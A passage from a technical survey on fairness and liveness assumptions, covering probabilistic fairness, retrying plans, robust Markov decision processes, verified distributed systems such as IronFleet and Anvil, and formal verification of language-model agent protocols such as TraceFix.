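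Suppose a system has ten states, all its choices are random, and no transition has a probability below 0.1. Suppose also that the goal stays reachable from every state that the system can get into. A shortest route to the goal takes at most nine steps, so from any state the run reaches the goal within nine steps with probability at least 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The probability of missing the goal in k successive blocks of nine steps is at most

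(1 − 0.1⁹)ᵏ,

which tends to 0 as k grows. The run therefore reaches the goal with probability one. Conversely, if the system can get into a state from which the goal is unreachable, it does so with positive probability, and the probability of reaching the goal is below one.

Checking that the goal stays reachable from everywhere is also the test for liveness under strong fairness of transitions. So any property of the form "the system eventually reaches one of these states" holds under both assumptions or under neither. The result is the same whether a supplier accepts 99% of requests or one in a million, but the waits are very different. In the ten-state example, the argument only guarantees a mean wait of at most nine billion steps.

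Van Glabbeek and Höfner define probabilistic fairness without fixing specific probabilities. Under their definition, a liveness property holds if it has probability one for every assignment of positive probabilities to the transitions. They prove that this is equivalent to strong fairness of transitions, even on infinite systems, provided that each state has at most countably many outgoing transitions.

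On infinite systems, however, it is no longer enough that the goal stays reachable. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give a program in which a variable can drift upwards forever despite occasional decreases. An agent with a backlog of tasks can behave the same way. Suppose the backlog grows by one task with probability 2/3 at each step and shrinks by one with probability 1/3. An empty backlog is always reachable. Let r be the probability that the backlog ever becomes one task shorter than it is now. Either it shrinks at once, or it grows and then has to shrink twice, so

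r = 1/3 + (2/3)r².

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct because the backlog grows on average. A backlog of ten tasks therefore clears with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The result here depends on the actual probabilities, because if growing and shrinking are equally likely, the same calculation gives r = 1 and any backlog clears with probability one.

### Plans that retry

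Researchers in AI planning use this equivalence to justify plans that repeat an action until it succeeds. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, give the example of a robot that tries to remove a block from a table. Every attempt may fail, so no plan can guarantee success, but a plan that repeats the attempt should succeed after finitely many failures.

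In AI planning, a strong cyclic plan may loop, but the goal must stay reachable from every state the plan can lead to. The plan "ask the supplier, and if it refuses, ask again" is strong cyclic if the supplier can still accept after any number of refusals. If the supplier may blacklist the agent after a refusal, the plan is not strong cyclic, because a blacklisted agent cannot reach the goal. Several software tools search for strong cyclic plans.

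Aminof and colleagues compare two ways of making "a finite amount of bad luck" precise:

- Stochastic fairness assumes that every possible outcome of an action has some positive probability, which may be unknown. The plan has to succeed with probability one.
- State-action fairness does not mention probabilities. If the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, then each possible outcome follows infinitely often. The plan has to succeed on every run that meets this condition. (This is a "language-theoretic" notion, because it is a condition on individual runs.)

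The two assumptions lead to the same verdict on a plan that uses finite memory and only has to reach a goal state, but they can lead to different verdicts when the goal concerns the order of events. Suppose a purchase needs two approvals in a row from another agent, which answers "approve" or "refuse" each time. If the answers are random with fixed positive probabilities, two consecutive approvals eventually occur with probability one. An agent that strictly alternates between approving and refusing satisfies state-action fairness, because it gives both answers infinitely often, but it never approves twice in a row, so the purchase never goes through.

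Aminof and colleagues found that this difference caused errors in three published algorithms. The algorithms add a record of progress towards the goal to each state of the model, then look for a fair plan in the larger model. In the purchase example, the record would show whether the last answer was an approval. Fairness would then require "approve after an approval" to happen as a separate outcome, which rules out the alternating agent. The algorithm reports that the plan works, although the original assumption allows a counterparty that defeats it.

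The same algorithms are correct under stochastic fairness, because adding a record to the state does not change any probabilities. One of them comes from *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, by De Giacomo and Rubin, two of the three people who later corrected the mistake. The corrected algorithm for state-action fairness takes time doubly exponential in the length of the goal, and Aminof and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for that complexity class.

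Both assumptions apply to every outcome of every action, which is too strong when another agent decides some of the outcomes. *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints* (De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina) instead lets the modeller state which effects must keep occurring.

### How long the client waits

Suppose a counterparty accepts each request with probability 0.1, independently of its earlier answers. The probability that a client is still waiting after n requests is 0.9ⁿ, because the counterparty must have refused all n. After 20 requests, about 12% of clients are still waiting (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

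To find the mean wait, add up the probabilities that the client has to make a first request, a second, a third and so on. The client makes request number n + 1 only if the first n failed, so the mean number of requests is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

A stated probability also makes the assumption testable, as Dijkstra wanted. If the counterparty refuses 100 requests in a row, the developer can reject an acceptance probability of 0.1, because such a streak would have probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 27 in a million. The same streak wouldn't rule out "some positive probability", because a counterparty that accepts one request in a thousand refuses 100 in a row about 90% of the time.

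Now suppose that the counterparty loses interest the more often it hears from a client, and accepts the nth request with probability 1/(n + 1)². It accepts the first request with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. Every request has a positive chance. The probability of refusing the nth request is

1 − 1/(n + 1)² = n(n + 2) / (n + 1)².

To find the probability that a client is still waiting after N requests, multiply these terms from n = 1 to N. The product splits into two parts in which nearly everything cancels:

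(1/2 · 2/3 · … · N/(N + 1)) × (3/2 · 4/3 · … · (N + 2)/(N + 1)) = 1/(N + 1) × (N + 2)/2.

The result, (N + 2) / (2(N + 1)), tends to 1/2 as N grows. Half of all clients wait forever.

The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the counterparty accepts the nth request with probability 1/(n + 1). By the same kind of cancellation, 1/(N + 1) of the clients are still waiting after N requests.

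| Requests so far | Waiting if the chance is always 0.1 | Waiting if the chance is 1/(n + 1) | Waiting if the chance is 1/(n + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 20 | 12% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| Without limit | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Mean number of requests | 10 | Infinite | Infinite |

In all of these cases, the answers were independent and every chance was positive. For the clients who wait forever, however, the chance was not fixed. When the answers are independent and no single chance equals 1, a client is certain to succeed eventually if and only if the chances add up to infinity. The sum of 1/(n + 1) is infinite, so a client with those chances is certain to succeed, but the sum grows so slowly that the mean wait is also infinite. The sum of 1/(n + 1)² is about 0.64, so a client with those chances may wait forever.

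A modeller can miss this problem by using a single state for "the client asks", with a fixed positive chance of acceptance. The finite-state argument then proves that every client succeeds with probability one. But the true chance depends on the number of earlier requests, so an accurate model needs a separate state for each number, and therefore infinitely many states. Van Glabbeek and Höfner use the general form of this example in their equivalence proof. If a run avoids the goal forever without repeating a state, they can assign positive probabilities to the transitions that leave the run so that the system still stays on it with positive probability.

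Strong fairness also hides this problem if the modeller makes "accept" a single task, because it then excludes every run in which the counterparty refuses forever, even though half of all clients experience such a run.

### Counterparties that remember, learn or collude

Another agent can differ from a coin in ways other than a fading chance. Suppose half of all counterparties accept each request with probability 0.2, and the other half never accept. A client that doesn't know which kind it faces has a 0.1 chance of success on the first request, just like a client of the steady counterparty, but half of these clients wait forever.

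The answers here are not independent, because they all depend on the same hidden policy, and each refusal is evidence about that policy. After 20 refusals, the probability that the counterparty is the accepting kind has dropped from 50% to about 1.1%, and the chance that it accepts the next request is about 0.2%. Bob is in this position when he keeps phoning Alice.

An agent that learns can produce the same effect gradually. If it starts with a 0.1 chance of granting a request and learns to halve that chance after every refusal, the chances add up to only 0.2, and about 81% of clients never succeed. It may have learned this for a good reason, such as that most clients that repeat a request are sending spam.

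Collusion undermines the common precaution of asking several agents. If ten suppliers each accept with probability 0.1 and decide independently, they all refuse with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If nine of them copy the tenth, they all refuse with probability 0.9, so asking ten suppliers is no better than asking one. This can also happen without collusion if the suppliers run the same software on the same data.

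A modeller can handle some of this by extending the states to record a finite amount of information, such as which policy the counterparty follows or whether it has refused three times. If the modeller doesn't know how common each policy is, the scheduler can choose the policy at the start. The minimum probability of success is then 0 if one of the policies is to always refuse.

A weaker condition, which doesn't require independence between requests, covers many agents with memory. It requires the chance of acceptance to be at least c after every possible history. Each new request then multiplies the probability of continued failure by at most 1 − c, so the client is still waiting after n requests with probability at most (1 − c)ⁿ. With c = 0.05, the probability of still waiting after 20 requests is at most 36%, and the mean wait is at most 20 requests. But past records can't establish this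 lower bound for an agent that may change its policy.

### Probabilities known only within limits

Several works from 2026 develop verification methods for probabilities that can vary within stated limits. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studies robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a set of possible probability distributions. At every step the agent chooses an action, and then an adversarial environment picks a distribution from the set. The environment can base this choice on the agent's action and the whole history. The value of a state is the highest probability of success that the agent can guarantee against every such environment.

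They describe success by parity objectives. Each state has a whole number, called its colour, and a run succeeds if the largest colour it visits infinitely often is even. Parity objectives can express all the temporal-logic requirements discussed so far, though the states may need to include a record of earlier events. For the strong-fairness formula GF available ⇒ GF taken, for example, give colour 2 to states where the option has just been taken, colour 1 to other states where it is available, and colour 0 to the rest. A run then fails exactly when the option is available infinitely often but taken only finitely often.

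Asadi and colleagues prove that the agent has a best policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and that the environment has a worst response that always picks the same distribution for a given state and action. A counterparty that remembers and learns can therefore do no more harm than one without memory, provided that its probabilities stay within the set. For example, if the chance of acceptance must stay between 0.05 and 0.15, the worst counterparty uses 0.05 every time, and if the interval starts at 0, it never accepts.

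The sets must be describable by linear inequalities, as intervals around estimated probabilities are. When the agent has no choices, the worst-case probability takes polynomial time to compute. When it has choices, the algorithm starts with some policy, computes its worst case, improves the policy, and repeats until no improvement is possible. Earlier methods could decide whether an agent can succeed with probability one, or with positive probability, but could not compute the exact values in between.

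The alternative is to turn the problem into an ordinary game in which the environment's extreme choices become separate moves. Asadi and colleagues compared this with their own method on three families of test problems. Their method scaled much better on two, where the number of possible next states grows with problem size. The ordinary game was faster on the third, Frozen Lake, where each action has few possible outcomes. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) applies the game approach to agents that see only part of the state.

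### Uncertain probabilities with several agents

In a multi-agent system, the verified agent faces other agents as well as uncertain probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) models two players who choose actions simultaneously. Each combination of actions leads to a random next state, and the modeller knows only an interval for each probability. An imaginary third player called nature picks the actual probabilities.

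If the two players have opposite goals, nature joins the opponent, and the problem becomes an ordinary game between two sides. If each player has its own goal, nature tries to minimise the total the players achieve, and He and Parker look for strategies that remain a Nash equilibrium whatever nature picks. Such strategies may not exist even if the game has an equilibrium for each choice of probabilities, because a different choice can give a player a reason to deviate.

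They extended the model checker PRISM-games and ran it on existing examples, allowing probabilities to be off by a small amount in either direction (0.01 in the examples below).

| Example | States | Time, exact probabilities | Time, intervals | Result, exact | Result, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio user against a jammer | 531 | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Radio user against a jammer, larger | 1,623 | 1.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 0.77 | 0.71 |
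| Two robots with separate goals | 226 | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Two robots, larger | 3,970 | 1 second | 55 seconds | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Two robots, largest | 20,450 | 9 seconds | 48 minutes | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The result for the radio user is the probability of sending successfully in at least half of the time slots. For the robots, it is the sum of their probabilities of success, so it can exceed 1. An error of 0.01 in individual probabilities lowered the guarantees by 0.04 to 0.09, because small errors add up over many steps. With opposite goals, using intervals roughly doubled the running time at most, and the tool handled models with over two million states. With separate goals, the running time rose much faster.

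He and Parker require every possible transition to keep a positive lower bound on its probability. This makes the computation tractable, but it excludes a counterparty whose chance of accepting approaches zero. Their method covers reaching a target and collecting rewards, and they leave more general temporal requirements to future work.

Intervals can also be too pessimistic, because they allow the worst value in every state separately even when the same fact determines several of the probabilities. The alternative is to express those probabilities with a shared parameter. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two companies on a river. Each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its water, the quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x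 and low otherwise. If the quality is high and only one company treats its water, it stays high with probability 0.75 − x. The unknown parameter x lies between 0 and 0.25.

A company that always treats its water wants the quality to rise from normal to high and still be high one step later. If the other company always discharges, this happens with probability

(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x),

which is lowest at x = 0 and x = 0.25, where it equals 0.375. If the modeller replaced the shared parameter by two separate intervals, each probability could be as low as 0.5, and the guarantee would drop to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Shared parameters are a natural way to describe counterparties whose acceptance rates rise and fall together.

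Berthon and colleagues ask whether a coalition has a strategy that achieves a goal with at least a given probability for all permitted values of the unknowns. The agents see only part of the state and, to keep the problem decidable, have a bounded amount of memory. They consider three kinds of uncertainty and prove upper limits on the difficulty of each:

| Uncertainty | Does every strategy reach the target with the required probability? | Does a coalition have a robust strategy? |
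|---|---|---|
| Each probability may be off by at most ε | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᴾ |
| A fixed number of shared parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Any number of shared parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ℝ |

Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that an NP procedure can solve if it can also call a solver for NP problems. ∀ℝ contains problems that ask whether a statement built from polynomials is true for all real numbers, and Σ₃ℝ allows such statements to begin with "there are numbers such that for all numbers there are numbers". The results in the first column are for agents that see the whole state. The Σ₂ᴾ results are for coalitions whose own strategies are not random.

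In the first row, an error of ε can also add a transition missing from the original model or remove an existing one. With ε = 0.1, a counterparty that accepts with probability 0.1 may never accept. In the river example with exact probabilities, one company alone can make the quality rise from normal to high at the next step with probability 0.5. With ε = 0.05, one company can no longer guarantee a probability of 0.5, but the two companies together can still guarantee 0.95.

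These are theoretical results without experiments, and Berthon and colleagues consider it too early to implement such techniques for multi-agent systems.

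## Verified distributed software and real schedulers

Engineers have already proved liveness for distributed software that runs on real machines. Their proofs assume that networks, schedulers and neighbouring programs eventually behave well enough. How strong this assumption must be depends on the task, and fairness alone is too weak for one very common task.

### Agreement needs more than fairness

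To survive crashes, online services often keep copies of their data on several machines, called replicas. The replicas must process requests in the same order. They agree on that order by repeatedly solving the consensus problem, in which each replica starts with a proposal and all the replicas that don't crash must settle on the same one.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985), mentioned with finitary fairness, also applies to distributed software. It considers deterministic protocols in which one process may crash and messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. Any such protocol that never lets two processes decide differently has a run in which no process ever decides. The run is fair because every working process keeps taking steps and eventually receives every message sent to it.

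A simple protocol can fail to reach a decision even though every message arrives. In this protocol, the replicas elect a leader, which exchanges a few messages with the others to fix a decision. If the leader crashes, the others must replace it, but they can't tell a crashed leader from a slow one, so they use a timeout. Suppose the timeout starts at one second and doubles after every failed attempt. If the network slows down at the same rate, so that the first leader needs two seconds, the second four and the third eight, the others replace every leader before it finishes.

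Now suppose that the exchange never takes more than ten seconds. The fifth leader has 16 seconds and succeeds, although nobody told the replicas about the ten-second limit. This is the idea behind partial synchrony, which Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) introduced in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. Delays and processing speeds have bounds, but the bounds may be unknown, or may hold only from some unknown moment on. (Finitary fairness uses an unknown bound in much the same way.)

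Even if the bounds fail, a well-designed protocol never produces two different decisions.

Designers state their timing assumptions in many ways. Chand and Liu's *Brief Announcement* compares the liveness properties stated for over 30 consensus algorithms and variants, and notes that nobody had compared them systematically before. A claim that an algorithm is live therefore means little unless its designers also state the conditions under which it holds.

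### IronFleet: replicas that all run verified code

In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2015) stated such conditions in full and proved liveness down to the running code. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before with machine-checked proofs for a practical protocol. They built two systems at Microsoft Research. IronRSL uses the Paxos consensus protocol to keep replicas of an application in step, and IronKV is a database that spreads its entries over several machines for speed.

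The liveness property of IronRSL is that a client that keeps sending its request to all replicas eventually receives a reply. The proof requires a quorum, a group of replicas large enough to make decisions, that meets five conditions:

- From some point on, each replica in the quorum runs its main loop at least F times per unit of time, and it never runs out of memory.
- From some point on, messages among these replicas and the client arrive within a time Δ.
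- From some point on, none of these replicas receives more than B packets in any 10B/F + 1 units of time.
- Their clocks are never wrong by more than E.
- None of them stops because a number has reached its maximum size.

The software doesn't need the values of F, Δ, B or E. The proof is by contradiction. If the request were never executed, then for any length of time T, some replica in the quorum would eventually become the undisputed leader for at least T. But a leader with enough time would get the request executed.

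The 10 in the packet limit seems to come from IronRSL's ten kinds of action, which each replica runs in turn. Each action then runs F/10 times per unit of time, so the action that reads packets runs B + F/10 times in the period allowed for B packets. It can clear them all even if it handles only one packet each time. Another party could deliberately exceed the limit by flooding a replica with packets, and the liveness proof would then no longer apply.

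IronKV needs weaker assumptions, because its liveness property is only that messages between its machines eventually arrive. Hawblitzel and colleagues assume that every machine's main loop runs infinitely often and that the network is fair, meaning that it eventually delivers any message sent infinitely often. Each machine resends a message until it receives an acknowledgement, as the sender does in the alternating bit protocol.

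Each machine also has a small scheduler that picks the next action in the main loop. Hawblitzel and colleagues proved that this scheduler is fair. It takes the actions in turn, so if the loop runs forever, every action happens infinitely often. The researchers also defined every action so that it is always possible. For example, a machine can "grant the lock" only if it holds the lock, so they used "grant the lock if you hold it, otherwise do nothing" instead. Weak, strong and unconditional fairness then coincide, and nobody has to work out when an action is possible.

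For the client and server from the first section, a single step of such a proof would show three things:

1. A waiting request stays waiting until the server answers it.
2. If the server runs the action "answer any waiting request", the request is answered.
3. The server runs this action infinitely often.

Together, the three conditions imply that every waiting request eventually gets an answer. The first two concern pairs of neighbouring states, which a proof tool handles well, and only the third uses fairness. Proofs about whole systems chain many such steps.

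Developing the method and both systems took about 3.7 person-years. The systems contain 5,114 lines of executable code and 39,253 lines of proof. For IronRSL, the liveness part of the protocol proof is 7,869 lines long, while the proof that the protocol matches its main specification is 3,379. Both systems worked the first time anyone ran them, apart from unverified pieces such as the client program.

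These conditions concern machines and networks. Every replica runs the same verified program, so the proof needs no separate assumption that the other replicas are programmed to cooperate.

### Anvil: a controller among other people's controllers

Kubernetes, a widely used program that manages clusters of machines in data centres, is closer to a multi-agent system. It consists of many controllers, programs that each compare part of the cluster with a description of its desired state and make changes until the two match. Thousands more exist for particular applications, and they all act on the same data.

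*Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical bug in a controller for ZooKeeper, a service that helps other programs coordinate. The controller first checks whether a network service exists. If not, it creates the service and then a configuration. If it crashes after creating the service but before creating the configuration, it finds the service when it restarts and skips both steps, so it never creates the configuration, however often it runs again.

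To rule out such bugs, they prove a property called eventually stable reconciliation. In the notation of the first section, it requires for every description d that

G(G desired(d) ⇒ FG matched(d)).

A controller should ensure that if the desired state stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and stays that way forever. Sun and colleagues report that testing tools had found 70 bugs that violate this property in 16 popular controllers, 69% of the bugs those tools detected.

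The formula is vacuously true if users keep changing the description forever. Users write the descriptions, so the controller cannot cause this, whereas the shipping agent could make its own formula vacuously true by blocking its loading bay. The controller also cannot know which description will be the last, so it has to work towards each of them. In practice it should reach any desired state that lasts long enough, though the proof does not specify how long.

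The proof rests on these assumptions about everything around the controller:

| Part of the system | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Actions of the controller and its surroundings | Weak fairness |
| Controller crashes and failed requests | Any number may happen, but they eventually stop |
| Two built-in controllers that update the same data | Each eventually pauses, until the verified controller has made another update |
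| ZooKeeper, for the controller that manages it | It eventually responds to every request |

Crashes never stop for good in a real data centre, so the second assumption is false. It is still useful because it allows the faults to stop at any point in a run. A long enough stretch without faults therefore leads to the desired state from every state the system can reach.

The third assumption deals with a race. Kubernetes gives each piece of shared data a version number and rejects any update based on an old version. A built-in controller keeps publishing the status of running servers, and every publication changes the version. If it always publishes between the verified controller's read and its write, the verified controller's updates fail forever. Weak fairness permits this run, just as it permitted the left process to starve at the semaphore, because a successful update is possible only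 intermittently. Strong fairness towards successful updates would exclude it, but Sun and colleagues instead assume that the other controller pauses.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the controller's surroundings eventually become stable, with no more faults, conflicts or changes of description. The second shows that the controller then reaches the desired state from whatever state it is in. One difficulty is that a request the controller sent for an earlier description just before it crashed may still be in the network when the restarted controller begins working towards the new description, and could undo its work. The proof therefore has to show that all such requests eventually leave the network.

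Sun and colleagues built three controllers this way, for ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit. Each took about two and a half person-months to write and verify. The liveness proof for ZooKeeper took about two of those months because the team was still working out the method, and the other two liveness proofs took about two weeks each. Together the controllers have 3,940 lines of executable code and 23,975 lines of proof. A user also has to trust 2,326 lines of specifications and unverified code, plus parts of Anvil itself.

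Attempts to complete the proofs exposed four bugs:

| Controller | Bug | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ZooKeeper | A crash between two steps of changing the number of servers | The controller can't continue after it restarts |
| ZooKeeper | An attempt to change fields that can't be changed | Kubernetes rejects the update every time |
| RabbitMQ | An old object remains because the garbage collector has not yet deleted it | The controller reduces the number of servers, which risks losing data |
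| RabbitMQ | Two clusters give the same name to their network services | The controller changes the shared service back and forth forever |

A widely used unverified ZooKeeper controller had a bug similar to the first one. Extensive tests with injected faults had missed it because it occurs only with particular timing. The official RabbitMQ controller also had the naming bug.

### When controllers interfere

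In the naming bug, two descriptions specify incompatible states, and the system repeatedly switches between them. This can happen without a crash or a slow network. Fairness doesn't prevent it, because every action already happens infinitely often.

Sun and colleagues could fix this because both descriptions went through their own controller. If a company installs another controller that Anvil's model doesn't include, the proof can't rule out conflicts with it. Such conflicts are hard to remove afterwards. *Garen* (2026), a paper from FriendliAI, analysed 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and found that many remain unresolved. Maintainers often reject proposed fixes because they would slow the system or break compatibility with older versions. *Garen* proposes changing the cluster manager so that reconciliation becomes atomic.

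A company can also check its particular combination of controllers. *Kivi* (2023) presents a tool that models Kubernetes controllers and events as processes and searches all the orders in which they can act. The tool checks these models rather than the source code, so it misses bugs that exist only in the code.

*KUBEDIRECT* (2026) describes a system in which a chain of controllers pass messages to start programs on the cluster. The designers checked it with TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic. They assume that all the controllers in the chain are connected infinitely often, each time long enough for messages to pass from one end to the other. This is weaker than Anvil's assumption about faults, because connections may keep breaking forever.

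The designers consider the assumption reasonable because messages take only milliseconds. Fast messages mean that a short connection is long enough, but the assumption is also about how often all the controllers are connected at once, which message speed doesn't show.

*KUBEDIRECT* also has a liveness property, which it calls a "safety invariant": if something holds at the later controllers in the chain, it eventually holds at all the earlier ones.

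Another approach is to prove that the built-in controllers pause as Anvil assumes. This would turn the assumption into a theorem, as in the second premise of assume-guarantee reasoning, and it is feasible because the controllers' code is public. According to a description of the project on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Anvil's developers are now verifying more controllers, including built-in ones.

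Until that work is finished, testing has to cover the rest. *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems* (Sun, 2025) presents Sieve, a tool that disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate and compares the outcome with an undisturbed run. Sieve found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers, of which developers have confirmed 35 and fixed 22.

### Bugs found after the proofs

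In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that remained after verification in IronFleet, Verdi (which implements the Raft consensus protocol) and Chapar (a database with weaker guarantees about the order of updates). They read the code, specifications and documentation, wrote test cases, and used a tool to inject network and file errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They also checked for bugs known from unverified software.

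They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the outside | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are impressive because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in mature unverified systems.

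The other rows show what the proofs assumed. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could make the verifier accept incorrect programs. Verdi's connecting code assumed that one operating system call would return a client's whole request, so the server crashed when it received only part of one. Another flaw let a client hide a command in the text of an ordinary request.

One of the Chapar bugs could permanently lose updates. Chapar's protocol was designed for a reliable network, but the connecting code sent each update only once, over a service that can lose packets. If an update was lost, clients of the receiving server never saw it, and later updates that depended on it could be blocked too. A fair network in IronKV's sense would not have helped, because it guarantees delivery only for messages that the program sends infinitely often.

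Three of the Verdi bugs crashed a server when a replica fell behind the others. A slow replica doesn't violate any fairness assumption, so these crashes could happen on fair runs.

None of the 16 bugs involved a scheduler that starved a component forever. This is weak evidence that real schedulers are fair, since finite tests can't reveal permanent starvation. The study also covers only three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues note that these are research prototypes and that they can't know how many bugs they missed. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a test kit that concentrates on them detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

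Sun and colleagues later tested their controllers in a similar way. They ran 993 functional tests and 854 tests with injected crashes, and found one bug. A badly configured ZooKeeper can keep running but reject all changes, and the controller then gets stuck. The controller's logic was correct for ZooKeeper as specified in the proof, but that specification left out this behaviour.

### What measurements of a scheduler can support

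Schedulers are more predictable than other counterparties, and researchers can record what they do. In a lock-free program, some thread always makes progress, but an adversarial scheduler can keep one particular thread from ever finishing its operation. In *Are Lock-Free Concurrent Algorithms Practically Wait-Free?*, Alistarh, Censor-Hillel and Shavit (2014) recorded the order in which threads took steps on a real multicore machine. Over long recordings, the threads took roughly equal shares of the steps.

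They then modelled the scheduler as random, with every thread having at least some fixed chance of running at each step. Under this model, every thread in a large class of lock-free programs completes its operations with probability one. The minimum chance of running plays the same role as the previous section's condition that the chance of acceptance never falls below some c, and here recordings support it.

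Other schedulers give weaker guarantees. On graphics processors, a waiting group of threads may be unable to start until a running group finishes. If the running group needs a result from the waiting group, the program hangs. In *GPU Schedulers*, Sorensen, Evrard and Donaldson (2018) described the guarantees of several such schedulers, using a version of weak fairness that protects a thread only under stated conditions. Existing programs needed more fairness than the schedulers' published descriptions guaranteed. A developer who assumed ordinary weak fairness for all threads would have relied on a guarantee missing from these descriptions, even if the program worked on the processors at hand.

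Recordings can't prove that a scheduler is fair forever, but they can support a bound. Suppose a developer divides a recording into a million windows of 1,000 steps each, and every thread runs at least once in every window. If the true chance of a window without some thread were p, a clean recording would have probability

(1 − p)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

which is below 5% for any p above about three in a million. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that p is smaller than that. The calculation assumes that the windows are independent and that future windows resemble the recorded ones. A different workload or a new version of the operating system could invalidate the second assumption, but the developer can then record again. If the scheduler's code is available, the developer can also inspect it.

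Unlike an ordinary scheduler, another company's agent may stall because responding would lose its owner money. Suppose a seller's agent has promptly answered a million requests for small orders, but its owner would lose money by honouring a large order at the agreed price. The same calculation would give a tiny probability of a stall, but it would assume that large orders resemble small ones. The agent's goal gives it a reason to treat them differently, and a record of small orders contains no information about how it will respond to a large one.

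## Formal verification applied to language-model agents

Developers can't predict a language-model agent's next message by reading its code. The verified agent therefore makes uncontrolled choices, as its counterparties do. Verifiers usually prove properties of the software around the language model and allow the model any output that this software accepts.

### The model's output as an uncontrolled choice

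A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰ ten-token replies, so no model checker can try them all. Verifiers instead group the replies into the few cases that the surrounding software distinguishes. They then check a protocol for exchanging messages and sharing resources, a plan the model has written, or rules about which actions are permitted.

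Suppose one agent writes a paper and another reviews it:

```
writer:    send a draft and wait for a reply
           if the reply is "revise", repeat; if it is "accept", publish and stop
reviewer:  wait for a draft, then do one of these:
             send "accept" and stop
             send "revise" and repeat
```

A small program called a parser converts the reviewer's text to "accept" or "revise", counting anything unclear as "revise". A model checker then has to explore only two cases after every draft, instead of 10⁵⁰ possible replies. It can prove that the writer never publishes a paper without an "accept", whichever language model does the reviewing.

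It can't prove that the paper is eventually accepted, because the reviewer may ask for revisions forever. Weak fairness towards the reviewer doesn't help, since sending "revise" is also a step. Weak fairness towards "accept" doesn't help either, because the reviewer can't accept while the writer is revising. The proof needs strong fairness towards "accept", as the train example needed it from the gate controller.

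Language models usually sample their tokens at random, but this does not guarantee that the fairness assumption holds. Some sampling settings give unlikely tokens a probability of zero. Even if "accept" always has a positive probability, that probability can shrink as the conversation grows longer, and if it shrinks fast enough, the writer may wait forever.

### From the proof to the running agents

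A safety proof about the model covers the running agents only if everything they can do corresponds to some run of the model. The model checker cannot establish this correspondence, so the developers need separate evidence for several links between the model and the agents.

| Link | Example of a failure | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes every output and every channel | The reviewer edits the paper directly in a shared folder | Restrictions that close all other channels |
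| The agents and their code follow the protocol | The writer publishes without waiting for a reply | A monitor that checks each step, or a proof about the code |
| The parser reads messages correctly | It reads "I can't accept this" as "accept" | Fixed message formats and tests |
| Tool results are true | A command reports success but did nothing | A check of the actual effect |
| The formal requirement means what people intended | "Accepted" also covers papers accepted by the wrong reviewer | Review by people who know the task |

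Links of this kind have failed before. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in verified distributed systems, 11 of them in code that connected the verified part to the outside.

If developers are unsure what a language model might do, they can add more options to the formal model of its behavior. This doesn't undermine safety proofs, because a safety property that holds with more options also holds with fewer, but it can undermine liveness proofs that assume fairness. For example, if the formal model includes an "accept" option that the real reviewer never uses, a proof under strong fairness relies on the false assumption that the reviewer will eventually use it.

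### TraceFix: counterexamples as repair instructions

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a language model to design the protocol as well as to follow it. Their system works in six steps:

1. A language model reads a task description in ordinary English and lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. For each channel it also lists the permitted message labels. A program checks that the list is consistent.
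2. The language model writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to ordinary pseudocode. It writes decisions that depend on an agent's judgement as "either/or" branches.
3. A translator turns the PlusCal text into TLA+, and the model checker TLC explores every order of steps and every branch within fixed limits.
4. If TLC finds a violation, it prints the run that leads to it. The language model uses this counterexample to edit the steps, and TLC checks them again.
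5. Once TLC finds no violation, the system copies each agent's steps into that agent's prompt.
6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or resource request that the list from the first step does not permit.

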